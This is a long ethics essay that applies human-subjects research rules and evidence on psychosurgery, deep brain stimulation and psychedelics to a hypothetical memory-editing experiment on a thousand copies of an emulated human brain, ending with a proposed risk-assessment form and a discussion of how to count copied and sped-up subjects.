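| Starting the copy | A life, if it is tolerable | Shock and confusion | A short first run in a familiar room |
| Testing its memory | None | Boredom and fatigue | Fewer sessions |
| Running it at 100 times normal speed | None | Isolation from people outside | Normal speed for most of the study |
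| Editing its synapses | Better working memory | Altered personality, seizures, loss of judgement | Animal studies, smaller edits |
| Keeping it in the study for eight subjective years | None | Loneliness and dependence | A much shorter run |

Running the copies at high speed cuts them off from everyone outside, and is done mainly to save the laboratory time. A board looking at the whole study might overlook the speed because it seems to be only a computer setting.

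The edit is non-therapeutic under component analysis, because the donor's memory was healthy and there is no treatment for experts to disagree about. If the donor had dementia, the same edit might count as therapeutic. The net-risks test leads to a similar result, because nobody can yet say that the copy's chance of a better memory outweighs the danger to its personality.

Under component analysis, the eight years of life the copy gets cannot justify the risks of editing it, because the benefits of one procedure cannot be used to justify the risks of another. A later version of the net-risks test lets a board consider the benefits of other procedures, but this justification would still be weak, since the laboratory could run the copy without editing it.

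Bernabe and colleagues object that both methods mix up four tasks: gathering information about risks and benefits, judging their significance, reducing the risks and making the final decision. They suggest that board members score each option and give each consideration an explicit weight. Suppose two members agree that running the experiment scores 20 out of 100 for the copies' safety and 90 for knowledge, while refusing it scores 100 and 0. Both give knowledge a weight of 0.5, but one gives the copies' safety a weight of 1 and the other 0.1. Their totals are:

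- first member: 20 + 45 = 65 for running it, 100 for refusing
- second member: 2 + 45 = 47 for running it, 10 for refusing

These totals show that the members agree about the experiment and disagree only about how much the copies matter, which a general discussion of "acceptable risk" might hide. They do not settle which members are right.

### Minimal risk and an emulation's daily life

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a study as minimal risk if the likelihood and severity of the harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations and tests. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) treats daily life, routine physical examinations and routine psychological tests as three alternative standards. A study that has a copy repeat strings of digits would easily meet the last standard.

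Daily life is a harder standard to apply. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* asks whether the standard means the daily life of healthy people or of the people eligible for the study, since invasive procedures may be part of a seriously ill person's ordinary day. The laboratory would determine an emulation's daily life. If technicians edited and restored an emulation every morning, another edit would be no riskier than its daily life, so the laboratory could loosen the standard by treating its subjects worse.

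The prisoner regulations in subpart C avoid this problem by defining minimal risk as the risks that healthy persons normally encounter, however dangerous the prison. A board could use the same standard for emulations, but it would have to leave out dangers that emulations do not face, such as traffic accidents. Otherwise, a laboratory could use those dangers to justify equally risky edits. The board should also measure risk over subjective time, because a risk that is trivial for one day may not be trivial when a copy faces it on 3,000 days.

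The memory change would exceed minimal risk by any sensible version of this standard. University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* excludes any project that causes, or tries to cause, a lasting and significant negative change in a participant's behaviour or attitudes. This is one university's interpretation, but few people would consider an experimental change to their personality an ordinary risk of daily life.

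### How much risk consent can justify

When subjects cannot consent and will not benefit, international guidelines cited by Segal and Wendler (2024) in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* allow only a minor increase over minimal risk, and only for research of compelling social value. A laboratory that relied on the donor's signature would have to stay within that limit, because none of the copies would have consented.

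Most regulations set no such ceiling for adults who do consent. Libertarians think this is right, because people may decide what happens to their own bodies. Utilitarians would accept any net risk if the benefit to others was large enough and there was no safer way to get it. Segal and Wendler reply with an imaginary study that gives each of ten volunteers a 50 percent chance of dying, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough patients had the illness, the benefits could outweigh the deaths, but Segal and Wendler think the study would plainly be wrong.

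Their explanation is that consent has limits. People make mistakes, so they are better off if their consent cannot make Russian roulette permissible, and letting others impose such a risk on them would not respect their interests. Emulations have even more reason to want limits, since a laboratory could choose what mood they were in when it asked for consent, and could make a thousand copies of one that agreed.

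Segal and Wendler do not think moral theory can set an exact limit on research risk, so they compare risks that people already accept. Donating a kidney carries a risk of death of about 0.03 to 0.06 percent. A kidney biopsy carries a risk of 0.0125 to 0.3 percent, which they conclude consenting adults may accept for research.

Suppose a board used 0.3 percent as its ceiling for lasting, severe damage to a copy. If the true risk were exactly that, the chance of 1,000 independent runs all going well would be

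0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.05.

The laboratory would therefore need about 1,000 successful runs before the board could be fairly confident that the risk was lower. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of one donor's emulation all use copies of the same brain, so a thousand successes would be little evidence of how the edit would affect anyone else.

### Necessity, animals and expected injury

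The Nuremberg Code requires that an experiment yield results no other method could provide, and that its risk not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. If the aim is better working memory in healthy people, researchers can test training or drugs on volunteers, and the problem has little humanitarian importance. If the aim is to restore memory after a stroke, the case for the experiment is much stronger. The laboratory would have an incentive to describe its enhancement as stroke research, so the board should check whether an emulation of a healthy donor could answer a question about stroke.

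Prior animal work would help less than the Code implies. Experiments on emulated mice could show whether the edit caused seizures or disrupted learning. But Baugh and colleagues note that there are no reliable animal models of human cognition, emotion and will, so the first edited human emulation would still face risks that mouse experiments could not reveal. Sandberg's principle of analogy would also require giving the emulated mice the same protection as real ones.

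The ban on unnecessary suffering applies most directly to the length of the run. If 90 subjective days were enough to see whether the memory change worked, the laboratory could finish in less than 22 hours at full speed and would need a separate reason to run the other 2,910 days. It could also program the computer to pause a copy at signs of panic, so that the copy would not suffer while a technician worked out what was wrong.

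The Code also forbids experiments that researchers already have reason to believe will kill or disable subjects. This rule could stop the project before the thousand-copy stage, because developers searching for the right edit by trial and error on human emulations would expect to disable some of them. The Code makes a possible exception for experiments in which the physicians also serve as subjects, but it would not help much. A lead scientist who became the donor would be dead, and the surviving staff would be experimenting on the scientist's copies at no risk to themselves. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which proposes criteria for choosing the first person to emulate, would exclude anyone too close to the research because they might feel obliged to take part.

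### Which consequences a board may count

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. According to the American Medical Association, the 2024 revision widened the purposes of medical research to include public health but kept this rule because of Nazi crimes and other abuses. Participants may still accept some risk for other people's benefit, but a board could not approve the experiment merely because patients would gain more than the copies lost. An unfavourable balance of risks and benefits can give the board a reason to refuse, but a copy keeps the right to say no even when the balance is favourable.

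Under the Common Rule, a board should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. A board reviewing a memory-editing experiment could count the importance of learning how to edit memory, but not the risk that an employer might later use the technique to make emulated workers more obedient, or that an army might use it to make emulated soldiers less fearful. The board could still consider harm to the copies during the experiment. There is a sensible reason for the restriction, since otherwise a board could block any study whose political consequences its members disliked. But somebody else, such as a funder or a legislature, would then have to decide whether the technique should exist.

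### Whether emulations should replace other subjects

The case for using emulations begins with the harm research does now. Animals suffer in experiments that often predict human results poorly, and volunteers in early trials risk permanent injury. An emulation could be a better model than a mouse, and the laboratory could save its state before a dangerous experiment. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect emulation of an animal as "the ideal lab animal", and Live Science reports suggestions that virtual animals could replace real ones in medical research. Belmont's question about whether a study needs human subjects at all also seems to support using emulations.

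For animals, this is a good argument. If an emulated mouse matters no more than a biological one, replacing the biological mouse with an emulation does no extra harm, and researchers might be able to switch off the emulation's pain. The benefit would come late, because developing the technology would use many animals. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* reports Sandberg's prediction that researchers would start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, then move on to mice.

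If human emulations are conscious, using them in place of mice would move the burden of research from mice to people. Using them in place of biological volunteers would move it to people who, unlike the volunteers, cannot go home.

The copies fit the Belmont Report's warning against choosing subjects who are easy to obtain or manipulate. The report adds that when research is risky and offers subjects no therapy, researchers should turn to less burdened groups first, unless the study directly concerns the burdened group's own condition. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) warns that it would be "far too easy" to dismiss a human emulation as nonhuman and subject it to painful experiments. The paper still supports human emulation under a proper ethical framework, and suggests using insect emulations to develop one.

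A board could test the argument for replacing biological volunteers with emulations by asking whether it would approve an equally risky study on the volunteers. If the board would reject that study, using emulations only hides the risk. If the board would approve it, the laboratory should explain why emulations ought to bear all of the risk.

Choosing the donor also needs care, because that one choice determines who all the subjects will be. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends donors of suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. That would reduce the risk of creating a distressed emulation, but it would exclude the people whose illnesses the research might treat. If scanning has to follow death, many donors will come from the very sick, another group that the Belmont Report says researchers may seek out because they are readily available.

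### Who would get the better memory

Nobody could apply the edit directly to a living brain, because no surgeon can reset millions of synapses one by one. Biological patients would benefit only if scientists found a drug or some other treatment with the same effect. The first to use the edit would more likely be whoever could afford to run other emulations. A company with emulated workers might gain a great deal from their better memories while the workers gained nothing.

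Under the Declaration of Helsinki, research on vulnerable groups must respond to their own health needs and priorities, and the group must stand to benefit. The copies have healthy memories, and an employer's wish for faster workers is not one of their health needs, so the laboratory could not satisfy this rule just by showing that emulations would use the results. A study of memory faults caused by poor scans would fit the rule much better, provided that damaged emulations actually received the repair.

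The Belmont Report requires that publicly funded treatments not go only to people who can afford them. Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, from a group that promotes brain emulation, likewise says the technology should benefit humanity broadly "rather than a privileged few". A board could ask for a written plan that gives subjects access to any successful enhancement. This would be fairer than giving them nothing, but it would not make a dangerous edit safe.

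### A provisional verdict

A board should refuse the thousand-copy experiment as the laboratory has designed it. The edit carries a serious risk that nobody can estimate, no emulated animal has undergone it, and the copies do not need it. The design also exposes far more copies to the edit, for far longer, than a first test requires.

Strong evidence that emulations feel nothing would remove most of these objections. Without such evidence, the laboratory could improve its case by showing that the edit was safe in several kinds of emulated animal and by aiming it at a memory fault that the emulations themselves had. It could then ask ten copies for their own consent and run them at normal speed for 90 days. Together they would live through about two and a half years instead of 8,200. The board could consider a larger study if those copies suffered no lasting harm.

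Even the smaller study might be unacceptable if the laboratory planned to delete the copies at the end. If deletion is death, the researchers would know in advance that their experiment would kill its subjects, which the fifth point of the Nuremberg Code forbids.

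## How an ethics board could assess risks to personality and values

The edit could seriously harm the ten copies in the smaller study even if they finish their 90 days cheerful and uninjured. Suppose one of them now remembers long lists easily and thanks the technicians, but has stopped caring about the donor's sister. Ethics boards mostly grade bodily injury and distress, and this copy shows neither. The US National Cancer Institute's standard list of side effects, which many drug trials use, includes personality change, but grades it mainly by how severe it looks and whether the patient needs hospital care. A trial using the list might therefore never record a change of loyalties in a contented patient.

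### Psychosurgery

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating psychiatric patients by having a surgeon damage their frontal lobes. American surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies, most of them in the decade after 1945. Many patients became calmer, and hospitals often counted this as success even when the patients had lost their initiative. Surgeons later turned to smaller and more precise operations. In 1974 Congress asked the National Commission, which was about to start work on the Belmont principles, to investigate these operations. Its findings are in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977).

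The Commission paid for studies of 61 adults who had undergone psychosurgery. A Boston University team examined 27 of them two to nine years after surgery and compared them with eight similar patients who had not had it. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined the other 34, including 18 whom it had also tested beforehand. In the Boston group, 14 patients had very good results and seven improved moderately. At MIT, nine of 11 patients with persistent pain got complete or nearly complete relief. The Commission concluded that more than half of the 61 had improved significantly and that surgery had not significantly impaired any of them, neurologically or psychologically.

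The teams looked for psychological impairment by testing intelligence, attention, memory, fluency and similar abilities. They found little beyond some difficulty in changing strategy on a card-sorting task and in learning a maze by touch. Interviews with relatives might have revealed a change of character, but none of the tests listed in the report measured what the patients valued. Other research was worse. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein reviewed 152 articles on the results of psychosurgery for the Commission, and 54 percent reported no objective test results.

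The success rate also depended on how the Commission counted cases. George Annas pointed out in *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery* that leaving out the pain patients would cut the rate to about 43 percent. Many of the remaining patients had needed a second or third operation, and counting their earlier operations as failures would bring the rate below 30 percent. The four surgeons had also volunteered their own cases. A laboratory could influence the results of an emulation study in the same way, so a board should fix the measures and the definition of failure before anyone edits a copy.

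The Commission would have allowed psychosurgery if a board approved each operation and evaluations were done before and after, but not on any adult who objected. It also said that surgeons should use psychosurgery only to treat individual patients, which would exclude the thousand-copy experiment. But its definition of psychosurgery covered procedures on healthy tissue only if they were meant to change behaviour or emotions. The laboratory could argue that it meant to change memory and that any effect on personality was a side effect. A board should therefore consider all the effects it can foresee, whether or not the laboratory intends them.

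### Deep brain stimulation

Surgeons increasingly use deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send pulses to a chosen part of the brain, usually to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Many ethicists have warned that it can change who a patient is. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found that the theoretical literature had grown while first-hand evidence remained scarce. Of the 64 primary studies they identified, 43 did not support a direct link between stimulation and personality change.

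That count is weak evidence of safety, because researchers studying tremor may never ask about character. When Gilbert interviewed patients in an earlier study, nearly half reported some estrangement from themselves. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, add that the trials Gilbert's group wants may not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. Data remain scarce. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covered 77 publications, of which 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and two reported original quantitative data.

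A symptom scale could easily overlook some of the changes that patients and relatives describe in interviews. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few mentioned impulsiveness, selfishness or excessive euphoria, and one man had begun to cry at films. Some of these changes disappeared after a few months and others stayed. Patients may also be poor judges of their own condition. Scientists interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* worried about people who did not recognise that their altered mental state was affecting how they functioned.

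*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful model for an ethics board. The researchers asked Parkinson's patients before surgery which three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their care partners then separately rated how strongly the patient showed each one, before surgery and six and 12 months after it. The researchers counted a shift of at least one standard deviation as meaningful. Among the 49 patients who completed the study, 23 reported 38 increases of that size and four reported five decreases. Their care partners reported almost the same numbers.

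Even the five decreases may not be real. The average of a patient's three ratings had a test-retest reliability of 0.83, meaning that scores from two occasions correlated at that level. If nothing has truly changed, the difference between two scores still varies, with a standard error of

√(2 × (1 − 0.83)) ≈ 0.58 SD.

A fall of one SD would then occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The patients gave 147 ratings on each occasion, so error alone could produce about six such falls, or more if single ratings are less reliable than the average, as they probably are. The 38 increases are too many for error alone to explain, but they could reflect relief or hope as well as a change in character, since the study had no comparison group.

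Studies without a baseline suggest the opposite. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) reports how 17 patients with electrodes and their close relatives judged, in retrospect, changes in the patient's "Big Five" traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness). Eleven of the patients and 14 of the relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic. But 10 of 15 patients treated with a drug pump instead thought they had become less conscientious, even though the pump puts nothing in the brain except the drug. The disease itself may have been changing both groups.

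Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function in Parkinson's disease*, compared 23 patients who had electrodes with 23 who took only medication. Extraversion averaged 23.0 in the first group and 27.6 in the second, a statistically significant difference, although the paper's discussion describes the two groups' personalities as comparable. The patients with electrodes had been ill for 17 years on average, compared with fewer than nine for the others, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the stimulation caused.

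Emulations would remove this difficulty. The laboratory could make several copies from the same saved state, edit some of them, and give them all identical rooms and tasks. Any consistent difference between the edited and unedited copies would almost certainly be due to the edit, though the result would apply only to one donor's brain.

### Psychedelic drugs

Trials of psychedelics are closer to the memory experiment in one respect, because some have measured personality in healthy volunteers. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported on 52 people who had taken a high dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Their openness scores rose, and among those who had a mystical experience, the scores were still higher than before the dose more than a year later.

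In a later trial, Brandon Weiss and colleagues compared psilocybin therapy with escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, in 59 people with depression. Neuroticism fell in both groups, with no significant difference between the treatments. The cause is therefore uncertain, because recovery from depression may change personality scores whatever the treatment.

Beliefs may shift too. In a 2021 study, Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed 866 people who planned to attend psychedelic ceremonies. Afterwards the respondents moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards the view that mind is present throughout nature, and most of the shift lasted up to six months. People who attend such ceremonies may be hoping for this kind of change. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues also followed psychedelic users over time and found that they attributed more mind to animals and objects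 after the drug but did not tend to switch between atheism and religious belief.

William Smith and Dominic Sisti proposed in 2021 that doctors offering psilocybin use an "enhanced" consent process that warns patients their personality and outlook might change. Such warnings are limited because, as the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued, nobody can fully assess some experiences in advance. These experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they want. A laboratory could let an emulation talk to a copy of itself that had already had the edit. The emulation would get better information than any patient does, but from a copy whose values the edit might have changed. This option would also not be available to the first copy to be edited.

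### What a board could measure

A board would need measurements from before the scan as well as before the edit. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) expect that becoming an emulation could itself shift someone's personality, desires and goals. They suggest running the first tests straight after the upload, before the emulation has had time to adjust. By comparing scores from the living donor, the new emulation and the edited copy, the board could separate the effect of scanning from that of the edit. Linssen and Koene also warn that no standard set of tests exists and that people sometimes exaggerate or try to look good.

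| Measure | Main sources of error | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trait inventory | Mood on the day, wanting to look good | A lost faith or friendship that leaves the Big Five unchanged |
| Value survey | People approve of nearly every value on the list | What the copy would give up for a value |
| Choices in set tasks | Scores vary widely from one session to the next | Rare and serious decisions |
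| Reports by people who knew the donor | Grief, hope, knowing about the edit | Private thoughts |
| The copy's own list of feared losses | Few items, rated by feel | Anything the copy did not think of |

The less reliable a measure is, the larger a change must be for the board to detect it. Good trait inventories have a reliability of about 0.9 over short periods, so a person's score has to move by 0.88 standard deviations (SD) before the board can be 95 percent confident that the trait has changed. At a reliability of 0.8, the figure is 1.24 SD. Many laboratory tasks that measure patience or risk-taking are much less reliable, and at 0.5 the score would have to move by nearly two SDs. A shift of one SD would take somebody from being more outgoing than half the population to being more outgoing than 84 percent of it.

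Set tasks are still worth including because they show what a copy does, as well as what it says about itself. An interviewer could give the copy money to divide with a stranger, or a chance to cheat unobserved, if it had already agreed to tests whose purpose would be explained later. A single odd result should lead only to a conversation.

The best informant on an edit's effects might be an unedited copy. It would know the donor's private reasons better than any friend could, and might notice that an edited copy had kept an old habit but lost the motive for it. However, it would share the donor's blind spots, and the same laboratory would control both copies. The donor's friends would provide an outside view, and they should talk to edited and unedited copies without knowing which are which.

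### Which changes count as harm

Before an ethics board can score risks to personality and values, it has to decide which changes matter. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses a definition of personality so broad that it includes movement and sensation. Under that definition, curing a tremor would count as changing someone's personality. A board would need a narrower definition, and would have to record whether the subject wanted the change, whether it was reversible, and how deep it went.

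Whether a personality change is welcome often depends on why the person had treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* notes that a change doctors consider a side effect in Parkinson's disease may be part of recovery from an obsessive disorder. Some researchers quoted in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* even say that treatment for depression has failed if personality stays the same. These reasons for accepting a change do not apply to the memory experiment, because the copies are not ill and a better working memory does not require new values.

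The depth of a change matters because people consider some of their characteristics more central to who they are than others. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published a survey of 248 people whose relatives had a neurodegenerative disease. Respondents were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person when moral traits such as honesty and compassion had changed, while memory loss had much less effect. A copy that stopped keeping promises would therefore have changed more, in the sense that concerns most people, than one that became somewhat more talkative, even if the talkative copy's scores on a personality questionnaire changed more.

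An ethics board would find it hard to assess a change that the copy approves of only because of the change itself. If an edit made the copy indifferent to its family, the copy might sincerely report that it was better off without the worry. If the board relied on the copy's opinion after the edit, a laboratory could get any edit approved by also making the copy content. The copy's earlier opinion isn't enough on its own either, because a cruel person who became kind might have rejected that change in advance.

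Doctors in the Netherlands faced a version of this problem with a Parkinson's patient, whose case Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004. With his stimulator on, he could move but was manic and could not make competent decisions. With it off, he was competent but bedridden. The doctors asked him while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They relied on that choice because he was competent only with the stimulator off. An edited copy might be competent both before and after the edit, in which case the board could not use competence to decide which opinion to follow.

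For a first experiment, a board could accept a change in values only if the copy agreed to it beforehand and still approved afterwards. Otherwise, the change would count as harm. This rule would sometimes classify real moral improvement as harm, which would be a serious fault in therapy or education but would matter much less in a memory experiment, where a change in values is not the aim. The copy also consented on the basis of its earlier values, and the board could not reliably tell whether the copy's new values were better or the edit had merely made it approve of them.

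### Whether restoring a saved state repairs the harm

The laboratory might argue that no edit can do lasting harm, because it can reload the state it saved beforehand. Suppose an edited copy has lost its affection for its family by day 60. The technicians stop it and start another emulation from the saved state. The new emulation loves the family as the donor did and remembers nothing of the past 60 days.

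Starting another unedited copy would not repair the edited one. The study already has unedited copies with the donor's old affections, and their existence does not cure the edited copy. If the edited copy keeps running, it is still altered. If the technicians stop it for good, they have ended the one subject who was harmed and replaced it with an unharmed one.

Somebody who thinks that the edited and restored copies are the same person can answer that the person has recovered, with a gap in memory. But that person would still have forgotten everything the copy learned and everyone it met in those 60 days, and most people would regard permanently losing two months of memory as an injury. The loss is smaller when the interval is short. If a copy had a seizure one minute after the edit, restoring it to its state before the edit would erase only that minute, and a board could reasonably let copies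 agree to this in advance. It could set the limit at one subjective hour.

Switching off a brain stimulator is a better model of reversal, since the patient remembers both conditions and can compare them. The nearest equivalent for an emulation would be to change the same synapses back in the altered copy. But the copy will have been learning with those synapses since the edit, so resetting them could damage its new memories. Resetting them would also be another edit, which a competent copy could refuse. A board should therefore classify an edit as reversible only if experiments on emulated animals have shown that the same running animal can regain its old behaviour and keep what it has learned since the edit. The existence of a saved state should not affect the classification.

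### An assessment form for the memory experiment

In the smaller study, the laboratory could edit five of the ten copies and leave five unedited. It should edit one copy first. In a 2006 drug trial in London, researchers gave six volunteers a new antibody in quick succession, and all six became critically ill, so regulators now expect researchers to wait after the first dose. The laboratory could wait 30 days before editing the other four copies, and extend the study to observe every edited copy for 90 days.

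Each copy would complete the form before the edit and 1, 7, 30 and 90 days afterwards. Assessors from outside the laboratory would score it without knowing which copies had been edited. If a result fell in the third column, the laboratory would halt the tests on that copy while an assessor interviewed it. A result in the last column would end the experiment, and the laboratory could not edit any more copies.

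| Item | Baseline | Halt tests on that copy | Stop the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | Average of three sessions | Any trait moves by 1 SD | The same trait does so in two edited copies and no unedited copy |
| Feared losses | Three characteristics the copy chooses | One falls by 1 SD | The same happens in a second edited copy |
| Commitments | Up to five things the copy says it would never give up | It becomes unsure about one | It disowns one, and says so again a week later |
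| Set choices | Money, honesty and risk | Two results fall outside the range for unedited copies | Never on this item alone |
| Outside reports | Two friends of the donor and one unedited copy | One reports a serious change | Two independently report the same serious change |
| Understanding | The consent interview | The copy can no longer explain the study | It still cannot a day later |

These thresholds are proposals, and a board could defend somewhat different ones. The rule for commitments is the strictest because they concern what most people consider central to a person, and because a memory edit need not change them. If the unedited copies also begin to disown their commitments, the cause is more likely to be confinement than the edit, though that would also be a reason to stop.

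The three sessions per trait score also have a purpose. Five edited copies, five traits and four follow-ups make 100 comparisons. With one session each time and a reliability of 0.9, a copy's score would cross the 1 SD line by chance in about 2.5 percent of comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.975<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.92.

Averaging three sessions held on different days would reduce this to about 1 percent, if the errors on those days were unrelated. A true shift of exactly 1 SD would still fall short of the line about half the time, so the form does not depend on trait scores alone.

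The original thousand-copy experiment could hardly use this form. Because the copies run at 100 times normal speed, the friends' reports would come far too late unless the laboratory paused the copies while it waited. Even with pauses, each friend would need 25 weeks of full-time work per round to talk with every copy for an hour.

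## Counting subjects when minds can be copied and sped up

The laboratory could truthfully describe the thousand-copy experiment to the ethics board as a one-month study of one donor, a study of 1,000 subjects, or 8,200 years of research. A board asks for the number of subjects to judge how much harm a study could do, how many people must consent, how reliable the results will be, and how closely to examine the plan. In an ordinary drug trial, one number is enough for all four purposes. A trial that enrols 1,000 volunteers for a month, for example, needs 1,000 signatures and produces 1,000 largely independent results. When the subjects are copies, the board needs a separate figure for each purpose.

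### What counts as one subject

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist by 2050, which raises a similar problem. A forecaster could count individuals, the computing work they do, their capacity for welfare or their influence on society, and the totals might differ widely. Individuals are hard to count when operators can clone them. Shiller mostly counts the social or economic roles that systems fill, so a model that plays a hundred different virtual friends counts as a hundred. Counting roles works for consumer products, but a copy confined to a simulated room may have no role except as a research subject.

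Counting computers would not work either, because the thousand copies would probably share one cluster of processors. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) notes that such clusters already interweave the computations for many chatbot replies, which makes it unclear how many minds there would be if the computations were conscious. A more practical test is whether two running emulations could respond separately, so the board should count two subjects if a technician could frighten one without frightening the other.

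### Whether identical copies have one experience or many

All 1,000 copies start in the same state. If the program contained no random noise and the simulated rooms were identical, the copies would keep having the same thoughts at the same moments. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or only one (Unification). If the copies spent their first hour in terror, there would be 1,000 hours of terror under Duplication but only one under Unification.

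Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing somebody might be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere, and Unification would imply that nobody could cause new suffering. Bruno (2008), replying on a mailing list, called this last argument wishful thinking. The objection is reasonable, since a theory can have terrible moral consequences and still be true.

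Another of Bostrom's arguments does not depend on ethics. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will get a reading of 3.1 degrees even if 2.7 is correct. Astronomers can trust their own reading because such observers are rare. But if identical experiences counted only once, reading 3.1 would be as common an experience as reading 2.7, and the measurement would be worthless as evidence. This argument relies on contested ideas about how observers should reason about their place in the universe.

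Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Zuboff, who imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece between opposite ends of an operating table. You never seem to move, yet you finish at the other end, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, wherever the tissue goes.

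Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, gives a better reason for doubt. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it is not obvious why running the same process in two places should produce more consciousness. It is also hard to say what counts as one run, because anybody could mentally divide every wire in a computer lengthwise and claim there are two computers. Bostrom had already argued that drawing an imaginary line down each wire changes nothing, but that inserting insulation along the line creates two computers, because the halves could then respond to different inputs, even if they never receive them.

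Kent also asks whether emulating the life of one dying woman, Alice, a billion times would be as good as emulating a billion different people once each, and finds it hard to believe that it would. But this question is about the value of adding happy lives, and a person could think that a second identical happy life adds little while a second identical torture is as bad as the first.

The laboratory can avoid most of this dispute by running one emulation and copying it only when the copies have to be treated differently. Identical copies in identical rooms produce identical results, so the extra 999 would add no information. Running fewer copies saves electricity under either view and, if Duplication is true, also prevents a great deal of possible suffering.

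Engineers run some safety-critical software on two processors in step and compare the results. A laboratory that checked an emulation for errors this way might double the number of subjects without meaning to. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, a 2013 paper, considers a second computer that only copies each state of the first, and another that also recomputes each state. By Bostrom's reasoning, the computer that only copies would not be a second subject, because it could not respond to inputs of its own. The one that also recomputes is a harder case, so a board could ask for error checks that do not rerun the whole emulation.

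### After the copies diverge

Even a small difference would be enough to make the copies separate people. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes a machine that replicates a man called Bob, and counts two people afterwards even if the only difference in their experiences is that one sees a 0 in an experiment and the other sees a 1. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) argues that copies would become as different as twins. That exaggerates the difference at first, since copies would start with all the same childhood memories, unlike twins.

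Kent points out that a trivial difference, such as one dot in the visual field being a slightly different shade, can hardly matter much to the value of a life. Anyone who gave less weight to identical copies would therefore also have to give less weight to nearly identical ones, and gradually increase that weight as the copies diverged. After eight subjective years, some of them spent with an altered memory, there would be little reason to give any copy less than full weight. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argue, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist, which would mean that copy 1,000 matters as much as copy 1.

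*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting an emulation when other copies exist "seems at worst like property damage". The claim is much less plausible once the deleted copy has memories the others lack.

### Measuring exposure in subjective time

The figure of 8,200 years is based on the assumption that a day of subjective time matters equally at any speed. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quotes Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a brain and watches the world through a camera, so that the world seems to have slowed down a thousandfold. To an emulation running at the laboratory's 100 times normal speed, a cup falling off a table would seem to take about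 40 seconds to reach the floor.

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, disputes the idea that a pain is worse if it lasts longer in subjective time. People in car crashes often report that time slowed down, perhaps because their thoughts sped up relative to events around them. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because other thoughts are running faster at the same time. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and faster minds have more frames per second. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience could also feel pain, so the number of frames cannot be the basic measure of how much pain there is.

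Mogensen also questions the thought experiment that persuades many people to use subjective time. Scientists record every detail of a woman's neural activity throughout her life, then replay it on a computer, once in under an hour and once over decades. She could not tell the difference, so it seems that both replays must contain the same amount of happiness and suffering. But to call the two lives indistinguishable, we have to match the moments of one with the moments of the other, and matching them by subjective time assumes the conclusion. If any matching is allowed, one second of unvarying pain can be matched, moment by moment, with two seconds of the same pain and would count as equally bad, though the two seconds are surely worse.

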